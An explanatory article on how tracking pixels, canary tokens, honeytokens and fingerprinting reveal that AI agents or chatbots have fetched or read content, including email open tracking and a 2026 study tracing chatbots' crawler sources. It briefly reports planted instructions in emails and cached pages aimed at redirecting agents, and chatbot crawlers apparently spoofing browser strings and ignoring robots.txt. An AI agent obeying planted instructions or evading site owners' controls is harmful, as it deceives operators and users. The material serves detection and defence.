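# How tracking pixels, canary tokens and fingerprinting reveal that an AI agent has read something

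## What a server learns when something fetches its content

Tracking pixels, canary tokens and fingerprinting are ways to find out that a person or program has opened digital content. All three rely on the fact that a computer must request a page, image or file from another computer, whose operator can record the request. A tracking pixel is a tiny or invisible remote image in a page or email. When it loads, its owner can tell that something opened the page or email. A canary token is a planted link, file or credential (such as a password or access key) that is unique to one place and sends an alert when anyone opens or uses it. Fingerprinting combines details about the visitor, such as fonts, screen size or typing rhythm, to recognise who or what has arrived.

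Advertisers and security teams developed these techniques to detect human readers and intruders, but the techniques now also detect AI agents. These are language models that use tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, to carry out a task in several steps. An agent that sorts an inbox or compares hotel prices fetches a lot of other people's content. Each fetch can produce a callback, meaning any network request that reaches the owner of a planted item because someone or something handled the item. A callback is solid evidence that a request took place, but whether it also shows that a model read anything depends on how the software loads pages.

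### One page load

*Populating the page*, an article on the web developer reference site MDN, describes how an ordinary browser loads a page. When a user opens a page at shop.example, the browser first queries the domain name system, the internet's directory, for the site's numeric network address (the IP address), and a name server eventually returns it. The browser then opens a connection with an exchange of three short messages. An encrypted site needs another exchange, which takes one round trip under version 1.3 of the encryption protocol TLS and two under version 1.2. The browser sends its request for the page only after these steps. The server replies with HTML, which contains the page's text and the markup that describes its structure.

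The server's reply contains the addresses of pictures, style sheets and scripts, and the browser requests these files as it comes across them in the markup. If the fonts, advertisements and visitor statistics sit on different hosts, each hostname needs its own lookup. A single visit therefore produces a burst of requests, often to several companies at once, and a tracking pixel adds one more. Its owner puts an image tag in an email or in somebody else's page, and any software that processes the markup in the usual way will fetch the image.

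A browser requests an image when it reaches the tag, before it works out the layout and paints the screen. MDN also describes a preload scanner, which looks ahead in the markup and starts downloads before the main parser gets there. A request for a tracking pixel therefore shows that some program parsed the markup and was set up to load images, but the image may never have appeared on a screen.

### One line in the log

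Web servers typically write a line of text for every request. The invented line below uses a common layout, which *Log Files*, a page in the Apache web server's manual, explains field by field. In this example, a shop has sent a newsletter to several thousand customers and put a pixel with a different file name in each copy.

```
203.0.113.47 - - [04/Nov/2026:09:12:31 +0000] "GET /open/r-58213.gif HTTP/1.1" 200 43 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36 ..."
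```

The number at the start is the network address the request came from. The shop can look up which company holds that address and, usually, roughly where it is in use. But Apache warns that if the user connects through a proxy (a machine that relays requests), the log holds the proxy's address instead. The two hyphens after the address mark empty fields for a user identity, which are filled only if the visitor has logged in or the server runs an old and unreliable identity check. The next field is the time, to the second, when the server received the request. It doesn't show when, or whether, a person looked at the message.

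The file name r-58213.gif is meaningless without the shop's table, which matches r-58213 to one customer's email address. The identifier marks that customer's copy of the newsletter rather than whoever opens it. If the customer forwards the message to a colleague, or has an AI agent read the mailbox, the server receives the same identifier and the shop's software records that the customer opened it.

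The code 200 means that the server answered successfully, and 43 is the size of the image in bytes. The hyphen in quotation marks is in the field where a client can report the page that sent it to the image. The last field is the user-agent string, in which a client names its software. The client can put anything in either field. The string above is the one Chrome sends on Windows. An agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome would send the same string, although its connection details or its way of clicking may still reveal that it is an agent.

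### Fetched, rendered, reached the model, acted on

Saying that an agent read a page can mean any of four things. Content is fetched when a server delivers it in response to a request. It is rendered when software builds the page from it, loading images and running scripts. It reaches the model when it enters the language model's input. The model acts on it when the content changes what the model does, such as when it follows a link in the text, tries a password it found there, or gives a different answer.

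A server's log entry for a page is enough to show that something fetched it. But many agents use tools much simpler than a browser, so they often don't render the page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents one that developers can attach to the company's Claude models. It retrieves text from web pages and PDFs, accepts no other type of content, and does not support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser. Because the tool returns only text, a tracking pixel in the page would most likely never load, even though the model received the text around it. Anyone who counted only pixel loads would miss the visit, though the page's own server would have logged it.

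Later requests for images, fonts and scripts are the usual evidence that a page was rendered. A measurement sent back by a running script is better evidence than an image request, since a program can download an image without rendering the page. Even a full rendering does not show what the model received. The harness, the software that turns a model's outputs into clicks, keystrokes and tool calls and passes the results back, may give the model only a screenshot of the visible part of the page, or only extracted text.

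Content can also be lost between a text-only fetch and the model. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's web fetch tool lets Claude write code that filters a page so that only the relevant portion enters the model's input. Developers can also set a maximum length, beyond which the tool cuts the text off. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by rhyannonjoy, reports a test with a limit of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The fetched document broke off in the middle of a link in the navigation menu, before the tutorial that was the page's main content. Another page, which relied on scripts, came back as a title, a notice and an empty menu. These are one person's tests, and they rely on Claude's own account of what it had received, but they fit the documented behaviour. For both pages, the site's log would show a normal, successful request.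 Search tools have comparable controls. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a setting of low, medium or high for how much information from a search the model receives.

A web server doesn't record when text enters a model, so the content's owner has to infer it from what happens afterwards. If a page contains an invented phrase that exists nowhere else and the phrase appears in the agent's answer, the model received the text. A request for an address that appears only in the body of the text is also evidence that it did. The absence of these signs doesn't show that the model never saw the text, because a model can read an instruction and ignore it.

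Actions such as logging in with a planted password or emailing an invented address leave clearer traces. How much a trace proves depends on whether ordinary software could have produced it without a model. A request for a link is weak evidence because many programs follow links automatically. Messaging apps, for example, fetch a page's title and image to preview a link posted in a chat. Use of a password is stronger evidence, since someone or something has to copy it from one document and enter it elsewhere. The design of the fetching tool also matters. Anthropic says that Claude decides when to fetch, and restricts it to addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier tool results. If the owner of a planted link can establish that a request came from Claude's fetch tool, the most likely explanation is that the model saw the link and chose to fetch it.

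Some of the four events can happen without the others. A text-only tool skips rendering, and content can reach a model without a new fetch if the model works from an earlier copy.

### Where the request comes from

If an agent runs on the user's own computer, for instance in their open browser, its requests go through the home or office connection, and the server logs that connection's public IP address. Internet providers assign addresses in blocks, and commercial databases match the blocks to places, so the content's owner can often identify the town or region, but seldom the street. The browser may also send cookies, small identifiers that a site stored on an earlier visit, which can link the request to an existing account on the site. A virtual private network or proxy hides the user's address, but the browser can still send cookies.

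Many assistants fetch pages from the provider's own machines instead. According to OpenAI's overview of its crawlers, ChatGPT may visit a page under the name ChatGPT-User when a user asks it a question, and the company publishes the network addresses these visits come from. Any client can put that name in its user-agent string, but a request that also comes from one of the published addresses is hard to fake, so the site owner can conclude that somebody's use of ChatGPT led to the page. The address doesn't reveal where that person is, because it belongs to a machine in a data centre.

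A server sees the address of the machine that connects to it. When a provider fetches a page for a user, the user connects to the provider and the provider connects separately to the site, so the site doesn't see the user's address unless the provider deliberately passes it on. Developers using OpenAI's search tool can supply a country, region, city and time zone to tailor the results, but these settings do not change the network address in any server's log.

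Providers also fetch pages without a user's request. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect material that may be used to train its models and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search results. If a site allows both, OpenAI may crawl it once for both purposes, so the server cannot tell from the bot's name, even when it is accurate, how the provider will use the page.

When an agent reads a stored copy of a page, the server receives no new request. OpenAI's search tool for developers uses the live internet by default but has a cached mode that searches only saved content. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes how, for some business, education and government customers, ChatGPT uses OpenAI's index and saved pages instead of a live search. By default, the search tool in Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, runs both search and page retrieval from a snapshot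 held inside AWS. Anthropic's fetch tool also keeps copies to avoid repeating requests, and manages them automatically.

In these cases the site's log contains at most one entry, from the day the provider copied the page. Agents that read the copy later add no entries, so an empty log is weak evidence that no agent has read the page. The reader may not know when the copy was made either, since OpenAI cautions that offline results may lack the date on which it saved a page. OpenAI also warns that saved pages can still contain malicious instructions, so a planted text can influence an agent long after the only fetch its author could have noticed.

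### From web bugs to canary tokens

*The Web Bug FAQ* (Smith, 1999) described tracking pixels as one-pixel images that companies put in web pages and emails to monitor who was reading. Its examples included two on the home page of the finance site Quicken, which reported visits to the advertising companies DoubleClick and MatchLogic. Its list of what the image's server receives is still largely accurate: the visitor's network address, the addresses of the page and the image, the time, the type of browser and any cookie set before. Email versions also sent the recipient's email address, in plain text or encoded. These images were later commonly called "web beacons" too.

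Smith's list includes the time the bug "was viewed". In 1999 it was reasonable to treat a fetch as a view, because a person was generally using the browser or mail program that loaded the image. Email marketers still do this when they report "open rates", but it is now much less reliable.

In a message to a security mailing list, *Microsoft Word documents that "phone" home*, Smith (2000) reported that authors could also put web bugs in Word files and learn over the internet where people were reading the files. The same method worked in Excel and PowerPoint files. A bug inside a paragraph could reveal that someone had copied the paragraph into another document. Smith, by then chief technology officer of the Privacy Foundation, saw tracing leaks of confidential documents as one use for web bugs.

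By 2003, security specialists were already using honeypots, decoy computers with no real use, on the reasoning that anyone who connects to one is probably doing something they shouldn't. In February of that year, Augusto Paes de Barros wrote to an intrusion detection mailing list to propose using accounts and documents as decoys too, and called them "honeytokens". Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded his message to the honeypots list. Lance Spitzner then popularised the word in an article published by Symantec (2003), which defines a honeytoken as a resource whose value lies in its unauthorised use. One example is a hospital database record for a fictitious patient named John F. Kennedy. Staff have no reason to open the record, so an employee who does is probably browsing out of curiosity.

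Another of the article's examples closely resembles later canary tokens. A company plants an email containing a login for a financial server in the finance chief's mailbox. The server is a honeypot, so any use of the login shows that someone has been reading the mail. If every executive's mailbox holds a different login, the one used shows which mailbox was read. Older precedents include mapmakers who drew non-existent roads to catch copyists.

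A tripped honeytoken alone doesn't seem to establish an AI agent's intent, since an agent told to search a whole folder will open the decoys along with everything else. The Symantec article makes a similar point about people, noting that whoever opened the file might be a confused employee and that establishing intent takes other evidence. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026), a proposal for generating more convincing decoys, takes a stronger position, calling any interaction with a genuine honeytoken an unambiguous policy violation.

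In 2015 the security company Thinkst combined the two traditions in a free service. Its launch post, Thinkst's *Canarytokens.org*, starts from the web bug and extends it to file reads, database queries and running programs. Thinkst acknowledges there that the basic concept is old. The service puts a unique identifier in a web address or hostname. The user attaches a note saying where the token will go, plants the token, and gets a message if anything requests the address or looks up the hostname. By June 2026 the service's guide, Thinkst's *Introduction*, listed 31 types of token, some of them specialised. The table covers the types that matter most for AI agents, with triggers as Thinkst's *What are Canarytokens?* describes them.

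| Type | What sets it off | What the alert shows |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | A query for a unique hostname, even from a machine without web access | That something handled the name; the address is often that of an intermediate name server |
| Link or remote image | A request for a unique web address | The time and the public address of the machine that made the request |
| Word or Excel file | Opening the file in its native application | That the file's contents were loaded by a program able to make the callback |
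| PDF | Opening the file in Acrobat Reader | The same, for that program |
| Cloud credential | An attempt to use a decoy key for Amazon's cloud | That someone or something found the key and tried it |

Most agents will not trigger document tokens in the ordinary way, because they extract a file's text without starting Word or Acrobat. Thinkst notes that its Office tokens are most reliable where the defender controls the installed applications and internet access. Document tokens can also raise false alarms, because cloud storage services routinely scan files. Thinkst sells a separate token for Amazon storage that it designed not to trigger during such scans. Credential tokens largely avoid both problems, because they work however the reader extracted the key, and hardly anyone uses a key by accident. However, they miss every reader who sees the key but doesn't use it.

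A honeytoken can work without making a callback, as the John F. Kennedy record does, if someone watches the database. Canary tokens don't have to be decoys either. A token link can sit in a genuine document, where every opening triggers an alert, legitimate or not. Many canary tokens are still honeytokens, because an alert is easiest to interpret when nobody had a good reason to touch the item.

Unlike the methods above, a text canary makes no network request. It is a unique piece of text that its owner detects when it reappears in a model's output. It can therefore show that content reached a model, which a pixel cannot, and it still works when the text is extracted from the page or read from a stored copy. It does not reveal when the content was read or from which network address, and it goes undetected if the model never repeats it or nobody sees the output.

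Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, argue that callback tokens fail when a document passes through a service that strips out active content, as AI services typically do. They instead hide an identifier in the text itself, using invisible characters, unusual spaces or look-alike letters from other alphabets. In synthetic decoy documents, they also encode it in the choice of words. A filter at the AI service then checks each upload for the identifier. In their tests, the filter recovered every identifier after ordinary handling and clean-up of the text, and 97% after deliberate attempts to remove the marks from the synthetic documents. The method works only if the AI provider runs the filter, which a document's owner cannot arrange alone. A match proves that someone submitted the text, but not that the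 model processed it, because the filter can block a marked document before it reaches the model.

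## Email tracking pixels when software reads the mailbox

Email marketers call a request for a message's tracking pixel an "open". Each recipient's copy has its own image address, so the sending software can match each open to a recipient. The open rate is the share of delivered messages with at least one open.

Mail programs strip out JavaScript but allow images and style sheets, according to *I never signed up for this!* (Englehardt, Han and Narayanan, 2018). Unlike a web page, an email therefore can't run a script to fingerprint the reader's browser or check that a program rendered the message, so its sender has to rely almost entirely on the image request. Reopening a message normally sends a fresh request, and a mailbox set to plain text sends none, according to the Italian data protection authority's guidelines, *Linee guida in materia di utilizzo di tracking pixel* (Garante Privacy,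 2026). Recipients who want to see pictures can't block only the tracking pixels, because the pixels have no standard name or code to distinguish them from other images.

Several large measurements date from the years when loading a tracking pixel usually meant that somebody had opened the message. Englehardt and colleagues built a crawler that signed up for mailing lists and collected 12,618 emails from 902 senders. 70% of the emails contained material that blocking lists classify as trackers, and about 29% passed the recipient's email address to at least one outside company when displayed. A program that imitated a webmail client displayed the messages, which triggered the requests even though no subscriber looked at them.

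In 2019, Hu, Peng and Wang gathered three months of mail from seven services that hand out temporary addresses for *Characterizing Pixel Tracking through the Lens of Disposable Email Services*. They found at least one tracking link in 24.6% of 2.3 million emails, according to PortSwigger's *50% of high-ranked domains can see when you open an email*. The Independent's *Tracking pixels* reported that the mail service Hey, which handled about a million emails a day, found pixels in two thirds of messages to personal accounts. The samples are too different for these figures to show a trend. Garante Privacy inspected one mailbox provider and one marketing platform, in October 2025 and February 2026, and concluded that senders use pixels in nearly all cases.

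### Gmail's image proxy

Until late 2013, Gmail asked users before showing images in a message. Rae-Grant (2013) announced in *Images Now Showing* that Gmail would display them automatically and serve them through Google's proxy servers. The sender's server therefore receives a request from one of Google's addresses instead of the reader's. According to Google's *Turn images on or off in Gmail*, senders can't use image loading to get information about a user's computer or location or to set cookies in their browser, but they may sometimes know whether the user has opened a message.

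The software engineer Filippo Valsorda explained that the proxy leaves that gap because each recipient's image has a unique name. The proxy has to request the image from the sender's server when the recipient opens the message, and that request works as a read receipt. The exceptions are messages that Gmail considers suspicious and accounts whose owners have chosen to approve images first.

Gmail also loads some images before anyone opens the message. Bird, which sends email for businesses, reports in *Update on the Gmail App Prefetching Images* that if a message arrives while the recipient has Gmail open on the web or a phone, Gmail may fetch all its images just before displaying it. The request comes from a Google address, and its user-agent string names an early version of Microsoft's Edge browser. Bird examined billions of recorded opens and concluded that these requests are false opens.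 Twilio SendGrid's *What Is the Impact of Google Prefetching Opens?* reports the same string on requests that arrive within seconds of delivery. If the recipient later opens the message, a second request follows with a different string.

Both companies worked this out from their own logs, and an older copy of Bird's notice dates from January 2022, so Google may have changed the string since then. If the string hasn't changed, a sender can use it to filter out the early requests. The sender can't use the network address to tell early requests from later ones, because both come from Google's machines.

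### Apple Mail's background downloads

Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* says that, with the Protect Mail Activity setting on, the Mail app downloads remote content, including tracking pixels, in the background "regardless of whether you engage with the email". The download passes through two relays run by different companies. The first company can see the user's IP address but not which outside content the user receives. The second can see the content but not the address, and gives the sender's server only a generalised identity. Apple's guide for Mac users says that Mail downloads the content when a message is received, instead of when the user views it. If so, the sender gets an "open" even for a message that the recipient deletes unread.

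One user, however, found that this did not happen on his devices. In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, Cardwell describes testing two iPhones connected to his mailbox through IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mail held on a server. Even after hours, the phones had not fetched images in the background. They fetched them as soon as he opened the message, although Apple's relays did hide his IP address. He also found that a special tag in a message could trigger a hostname lookup as soon as the message appeared in his inbox list, which would tell the sender that it had arrived. Cardwell says he reported the problem to Apple in early 2025 and that Apple closed the case, saying the feature worked as expected.

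He wonders whether IMAP or his location in the UK explains the result, and two phones on one account are too few to show how common it is. Still, the result means that a request from Apple's relays could be either a routine download or an accurate read receipt, and the sender does not know which.

### Security scanners

Mail systems also inspect messages for malicious content. *On tracking pixels in emails* (2026), from France's data protection authority, CNIL, warns that some mail programs automatically preload links, so a link for consenting to tracking could register an agreement nobody gave. CNIL therefore recommends that the link lead to a page where the person has to press a button. The record of a later CNIL webinar for technology suppliers, *Recommendation on tracking pixels in electronic mail* (2026), refers to programs that scan every link in a message.

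This is direct evidence of false clicks but only indirect evidence of false opens. A scanner that follows links without displaying the message will visit the sender's site but may never request the pixel. One that opens the whole message in a test environment will probably load the pixel, often around the time of delivery, and the sender will see the scanner operator's IP address. Products differ, so a sender can't assume either behaviour. The button on CNIL's page works against scanners because they don't usually press buttons, but it would be weaker against an AI agent instructed to handle the user's mail.

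### What one "open" is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much automatic loading dilutes the signal. Suppose 60% of mailboxes load images automatically, the other 40% load them only when the recipient reads the message, and 30% of recipients in each group read it.

Out of 1,000 messages, 600 go to the automatic mailboxes. All 600 pixels fire, although only 180 of those recipients read the message. The other 400 mailboxes produce 120 firings, one for each reader. The sender records 720 opens from 300 readers, an open rate of 72% when the true reading rate is 30%. The probability that a person read a message whose pixel fired is

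P(read | fired) = 0.30 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.30 / 0.72 ≈ 0.42

If a share *a* of mailboxes load images automatically and the reading rate is *r*, the probability that a message was read, given that its pixel fired, is *r* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*). The numerator is the reading rate because every reader's pixel fires in this example. If no mailbox loads images automatically, the probability is 1 and the pixel is a perfect read receipt. If all of them do, the probability is *r*, so the sender learns nothing from the firing.

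A sender who can recognise the automatic mailboxes can leave them out of the count. That gives 120 readers out of 400, or 30%, which is correct for the whole list if people with automatic mailboxes read as much as everyone else. It doesn't show which people with automatic mailboxes read the message, and the probability for each of them is still 30%.

In this example, a pixel that doesn't load is much more informative than one that does. The pixel doesn't load for 280 recipients, and none of them has read the message. In real mailboxes, people who read in plain text or block images can read a message without loading the pixel, and AI summaries may add many more exceptions.

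### Summaries before and after opening

How an AI summary affects open tracking depends partly on when the person sees it. Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (May 2025) announced Gemini summaries at the top of the email's content, mainly for long threads and messages with several replies. Someone who sees such a card has already opened the message, so Gmail loads the images as it would without the card. Any open the pixel records is therefore real, though the person may have read only the summary.

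Other summaries can tell a person what an email contains before they open it. Munis (2026), in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*, described AI Inbox, a Gmail view that gathers what seems most important before the user opens any message. Yahoo Mail can also summarise unread emails. In June 2026, eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail 'AI Summaries' to 1B+ Users Worldwide* estimated that Gmail's wider rollout of summaries might initially be relevant to about 1.5 billion users.

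Suppose, in the example above, that a third of the 300 readers now read only a summary shown before they open the message, and that generating the summary loads no images. The automatic mailboxes still produce 600 firings, but the other mailboxes produce only 80. Of the 320 recipients whose pixels don't fire, 40 know from the summary what the message was about, so the lack of a firing no longer shows that a message went unread. If generating the summary does load images, every summarised message registers as opened, even when nobody looked at the summary.

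Companies in the email business disagree about which of these happens. MediaCat reports a suggestion from the marketing technology company Omeda that Gemini summaries may be behind a change in its newsletter figures. If the tools open messages automatically to summarise them, open rates would rise. MediaCat acknowledges that this is unconfirmed and based on the summaries arriving at about the same time as the change. Twilio's *Mailbox Provider AI* takes nearly the opposite view, that summaries let recipients engage with an email in ways that opens and clicks do not measure. Neither company describes a controlled test, and there doesn't seem to be a published one for Gemini.

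Twilio's view looks more likely for ordinary text, because the mail provider already holds the message and a model can summarise the words without fetching anything from the sender. However, many marketing emails put their main offer inside a picture. To read it, a system would have to load that picture and perhaps the pixel too. Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) promises that Gemini processes only what a user's request needs and does not retain it. This promise covers data handling and is compatible with either view.

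The timing argument is also weak because Gmail's earlier practice of preloading images could produce the same pattern. If a new feature leads people to keep Gmail open longer, more messages will arrive during active sessions and more pixels will fire, even if the summariser never loads an image.

An inexpensive experiment could test whether summarising an email loads its tracking pixel. An experimenter could send identical messages, each with its own pixel, to two groups of new Gmail mailboxes, with summaries switched on in only one group. Nobody would open the messages, and both groups would have Gmail open for the same length of time. Each message would include an invented phrase to show whether a summary had drawn on it. If the phrase appeared in summaries but the pixels fired equally often in both groups, summarising would not be loading the images. Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's summaries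 would each need a separate test, because the result depends on how each product retrieves messages.

### Agents that read the mailbox

Whether a tracking pixel loads when an AI agent reads an email depends on how the agent accesses the mailbox. If the agent receives messages as text through a programming interface, the pixel does not load, just as it does not when a text-only tool fetches a web page. If the agent uses a browser to open the message in Gmail's ordinary web page, Gmail loads the image through the same proxy it uses for a person. The sender then sees Google's address and cannot tell from the pixel that the reader was software. Separately from the pixel, a message can contain planted instructions that try to make an agent send a request of its own.

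The table shows what the sender would see in each case. The entries for scanners, agents and summaries shown before the email is opened are inferences from how such software generally works.

| What handles the message | Whether and when the image loads | Address the sender sees |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, when the user opens it | On opening, unless Gmail or the user holds images back | Google's |
| Gmail's preloading | Within seconds of delivery, if the user has Gmail open | Google's |
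| Apple Mail with Protect Mail Activity | On receipt, according to Apple; only on opening, in Cardwell's test | A relay's |
| Security scanner | Varies by product, often around delivery | The scanner operator's |
| Summary shown before opening | Untested | If it loads, probably the mail provider's |
| Summary inside an opened message | On opening, with or without the summary | The same as for any other open |
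| Agent that receives only text | Probably never | None |
| Agent that uses webmail in a browser | When it opens the message | In Gmail, Google's |

### European rules on email pixels

European regulators treat an email pixel much like a cookie. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there, with narrow exceptions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, applied this rule to email pixels in its Guidelines 2/2023. The EDPB reasoned in the draft, quoted in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 2/2023* (2024), that a pixel amounts to an instruction to the user's equipment to send back an identifier. It made minimal changes to the draft in the final version of October 2024, according to an updated legal commentary on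 Mondaq (2023).

National authorities spelled out the consequences in 2026. In France, CNIL requires consent for pixels that measure and improve a campaign's performance or build profiles of recipients. It exempts pixels that help to secure a user's login. It also exempts individual open tracking for "deliverability" (getting mail accepted into inboxes) if the sender uses the results to write less often, or not at all, to people who don't open its messages. This second exemption covers only mail that the recipient asked for or that relates to a service they asked for. Under it, the sender may in principle keep only the date of the last open, not the time. Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that senders with existing lists had three months, until 14 July 2026, to inform people and let them object.

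Italy's rules are looser than France's in one respect. Garante Privacy allows a sender to calculate a campaign's overall open rate without consent if every recipient's copy contains the same pixel and the sender anonymises the related technical data. France's CNIL said in a webinar that its rule applies whether or not the data is anonymous. A French sender can use opens as an overall performance figure without consent only if it collected them for an exempt purpose, such as removing inactive addresses, and then anonymised them. Senders in Italy must tell recipients about the pixel whatever its purpose, and they had six months from the rules' publication on 29 April 2026 to comply.

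None of this guidance deals with AI systems that read mail. The EDPB's draft passage on email describes a pixel as a way to detect when "the receiver reads the email", and a recommendation by Lithuania's authority, VDAI (2026), also describes a person opening a message. The Italian guidelines and the French recommendation don't mention AI readers, though the French authority, CNIL, does consider automated behaviour as suspected fraud. A sender needs consent to use pixels to spot unusual or mass opens that might come from bots, for instance in a prize draw.

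Automatic image loading causes problems for both French exemptions. A sender that cleans its list by last open date will keep writing to an abandoned address if some program still loads the images. The time of the request and the user-agent string could reveal these false opens, but CNIL expects senders who rely on the deliverability exemption to keep only the date. The login exemption allows more data, including the IP address and user-agent string. In CNIL's example, the sender checks that an email containing a security code was opened on a device known to belong to the user. For a Gmail user, the request comes from Google's proxy and contains no information about the device.

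## Websites that gave every visitor different facts

A website owner can use text canaries to find out whether a page's text reached a model and which visitor collected it. The site gives each visitor a slightly different version of the page. If a chatbot later repeats a detail from one version, the owner can look up which visitor received it.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried giving every visitor different facts, using 20 websites and 22 chatbots. The "canary tokens" in the title are text canaries, which make no callback.

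### Serving the facts

Each of the 20 sites had its own newly bought .com domain and described an invented person or company. In a pilot study, for example, one page described a surrealist painter and another described an energy drink. The researchers wrote the text by hand and left ten blanks in each page for details such as a home town, a parent's name or the name of a college. They spread the blanks through the page in case a chatbot's software cut off part of the text. When a visitor arrived, the server filled the blanks with random values and recorded which visitor had received them.

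In this study, a "visitor" is a combination of a user-agent string and the autonomous system number of the network the request came from. This number identifies the organisation that runs a group of internet addresses. A crawler that returned with the same combination got the same ten facts again, even from a different address on that network. Each site had an average of 592 visitors by this definition.

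This definition is simple but coarse. Two companies that rented machines from the same cloud provider and sent the same Chrome string would count as one visitor and receive the same facts. That doesn't seem to have caused problems in the first round, where no ordinary browser string appeared in the results of more than one chatbot. Seiden and colleagues note that connection or browser fingerprints could separate visitors more finely.

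To make sure crawlers found the sites, the researchers submitted them to Google, Bing and Brave Search and placed hidden links on four other websites. Then they waited two months.

### Questioning and matching

The team questioned the chatbots in March and April 2026, using two prompts per site. In the first, they gave the name and a short description of the invented person or company, told the chatbot to search the internet, and asked about each fact that varied. In the second, they asked whether there were variant websites or discrepancies, hoping to draw out versions that other visitors had collected. In one exchange, ChatGPT answered that the painter grew up in Larrymouth and that the parents were Briana and Thomas. It replied to the second prompt that it had found no discrepancies.

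These prompts are strongly worded to extract obscure details, so the results show what a chatbot can retrieve under those conditions. It might retrieve less in response to an ordinary question.

A script then searched the answers for every value the sites had served and looked up which visitor had received it. The researchers counted a visitor as a source for a chatbot if at least two of the values served to that visitor appeared in the chatbot's answers. The two values could come from the same site or different sites.

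Before applying the threshold, they threw out many apparent matches. They discarded 928 of the 2,325 values found in the first round. Two thirds of those were numbers or dates, which chatbots produce for many reasons: a chatbot that gives 2024 as the end of its training data would "match" a site that had served 2024 as a fact. Another 207 were values that the server had given to more than one visitor or used for more than one kind of fact, and 102 were fragments of longer values, such as "Port" from "West Port". The threshold itself removed only one value.

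### How often a guess would match

A chatbot with no information about a site may still make up an answer that happens to match a real value. Seiden and colleagues put the odds at about one in a thousand for one value and one in a million for two, but those are the odds of matching one particular visitor. The script compared each answer with every visitor's values, which made a chance match much more likely.

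A calculation that is not in the paper shows how much this matters. It uses the smallest pool of possible values, 4,761, and the average of 592 visitors per site. It assumes that the chatbot guesses each value independently and that every value in the pool is equally likely. The probability that one guess matches at least one visitor is

1 − (1 − 1/4,761)^592 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. The probability that two given guesses both match the same visitor is approximately

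592 × (1/4,761)² ≈ 0.000026

or about 0.003%, one in 38,000. A single matching value is therefore poor evidence, and a second one improves it enormously. If the chatbot invents answers to all ten questions, it has 45 pairs of guesses, and the chance that some pair matches one visitor rises to about 0.12% per site.

The assumption of uniform, independent guesses is doubtful. Language models favour common names, and the software library that generated many of the values may favour some of the same ones, which would make coincidences more frequent than this. But most of the study's matches don't depend on the minimum. Claude repeated 88 values from across all 20 sites that had been served to Brave's search crawler, which lucky guessing can't plausibly explain. The weak cases are the links between the chatbot Solar and two of its browser identities, which rest on two values each, and the link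 between the chatbot Reka and Google's crawler, which rests on three values from three different sites.

### Which visitors supplied the chatbots

Eighteen of the 22 chatbots repeated facts that the researchers could trace. The other four (DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid) often replied that they could find no such person or company. They may still have had access to the pages without repeating anything from them.

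The table shows whose facts each chatbot repeated. It also shows whether the chatbot still repeated facts in two later tests, when half of the sites were offline and the other half carried a request for all crawlers to stay away.

| Chatbot | Visitor whose facts it repeated | Sites offline | Crawlers disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's search crawler | Yes | Yes |
| Claude, Venice, Vibe | Brave's search crawler | Yes | Yes |
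| Copilot | Bing's search crawler | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini | Google's search crawler | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity | Perplexity's crawler and Google's | Yes | Yes |
| Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka | Google's crawler and ordinary browsers | Yes | Yes |
| ERNIE | Baidu's crawler and an ordinary browser | Yes | Yes |
| Granite, Llama, Nova | Their own makers' declared crawlers | No | Yes |
| Duck.ai | DuckDuckGo's declared crawler | No | No |
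| Solar | Ordinary browsers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Step-3 | Google's search crawler | No | No |

Some of these routes were expected. For example, OpenAI publishes the name of its search crawler, and ChatGPT repeated the facts the websites had given that crawler. Such matches help check the method because they agree with what the companies disclose.

Six chatbots repeated facts that the sites had served to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers. In the most extreme case, Kimi's first-round answers contained facts served under 21 different browser strings, each on a single site. The researchers infer that Kimi rotates through a long list of strings, possibly to avoid detection. Two of the strings support this inference because they contain "Windows NT 11.0", whereas real browsers on Windows 11 still report version 10.0. A match doesn't show who sent the request, which could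 have come from the chatbot's maker or from a contractor that supplies it with web pages.

The search-engine results matter most to site owners. Seiden and colleagues write that ten chatbots returned text served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Their results table shows eleven, or nine without Gemini and Copilot, whose makers run two of those search engines. The researchers also checked which networks the requests came from, in case other crawlers had used false user-agent strings. All the Google matches came from Google's own network. Brave doesn't publish its network details, but snippets in Brave Search contained facts served to the same network as the matching requests, so those requests probably came from Brave.

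Some of these arrangements, such as Claude's use of Brave, were already public, but others, including Perplexity and Qwen's use of Google's copies, were not publicly documented. Blocking every crawler that Anthropic names may not keep a page out of Claude's answers, because the text in this study reached Claude through Brave. The owner would also have to keep the page out of Brave's search results.

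### When the page is gone and the answer remains

After the first round, the researchers took ten of the sites offline and questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Any fact from those sites that a chatbot still repeated came from a stored copy. ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity all repeated such facts both times.

The other ten sites stayed online with a new robots.txt, a file that lists which pages a site wants which crawlers to avoid. Its two lines disallowed every page for all crawlers. Twelve of the 18 chatbots returned content from both the offline sites and the sites with this file. Solar may have done so too, but the paper's tables give conflicting results for it.

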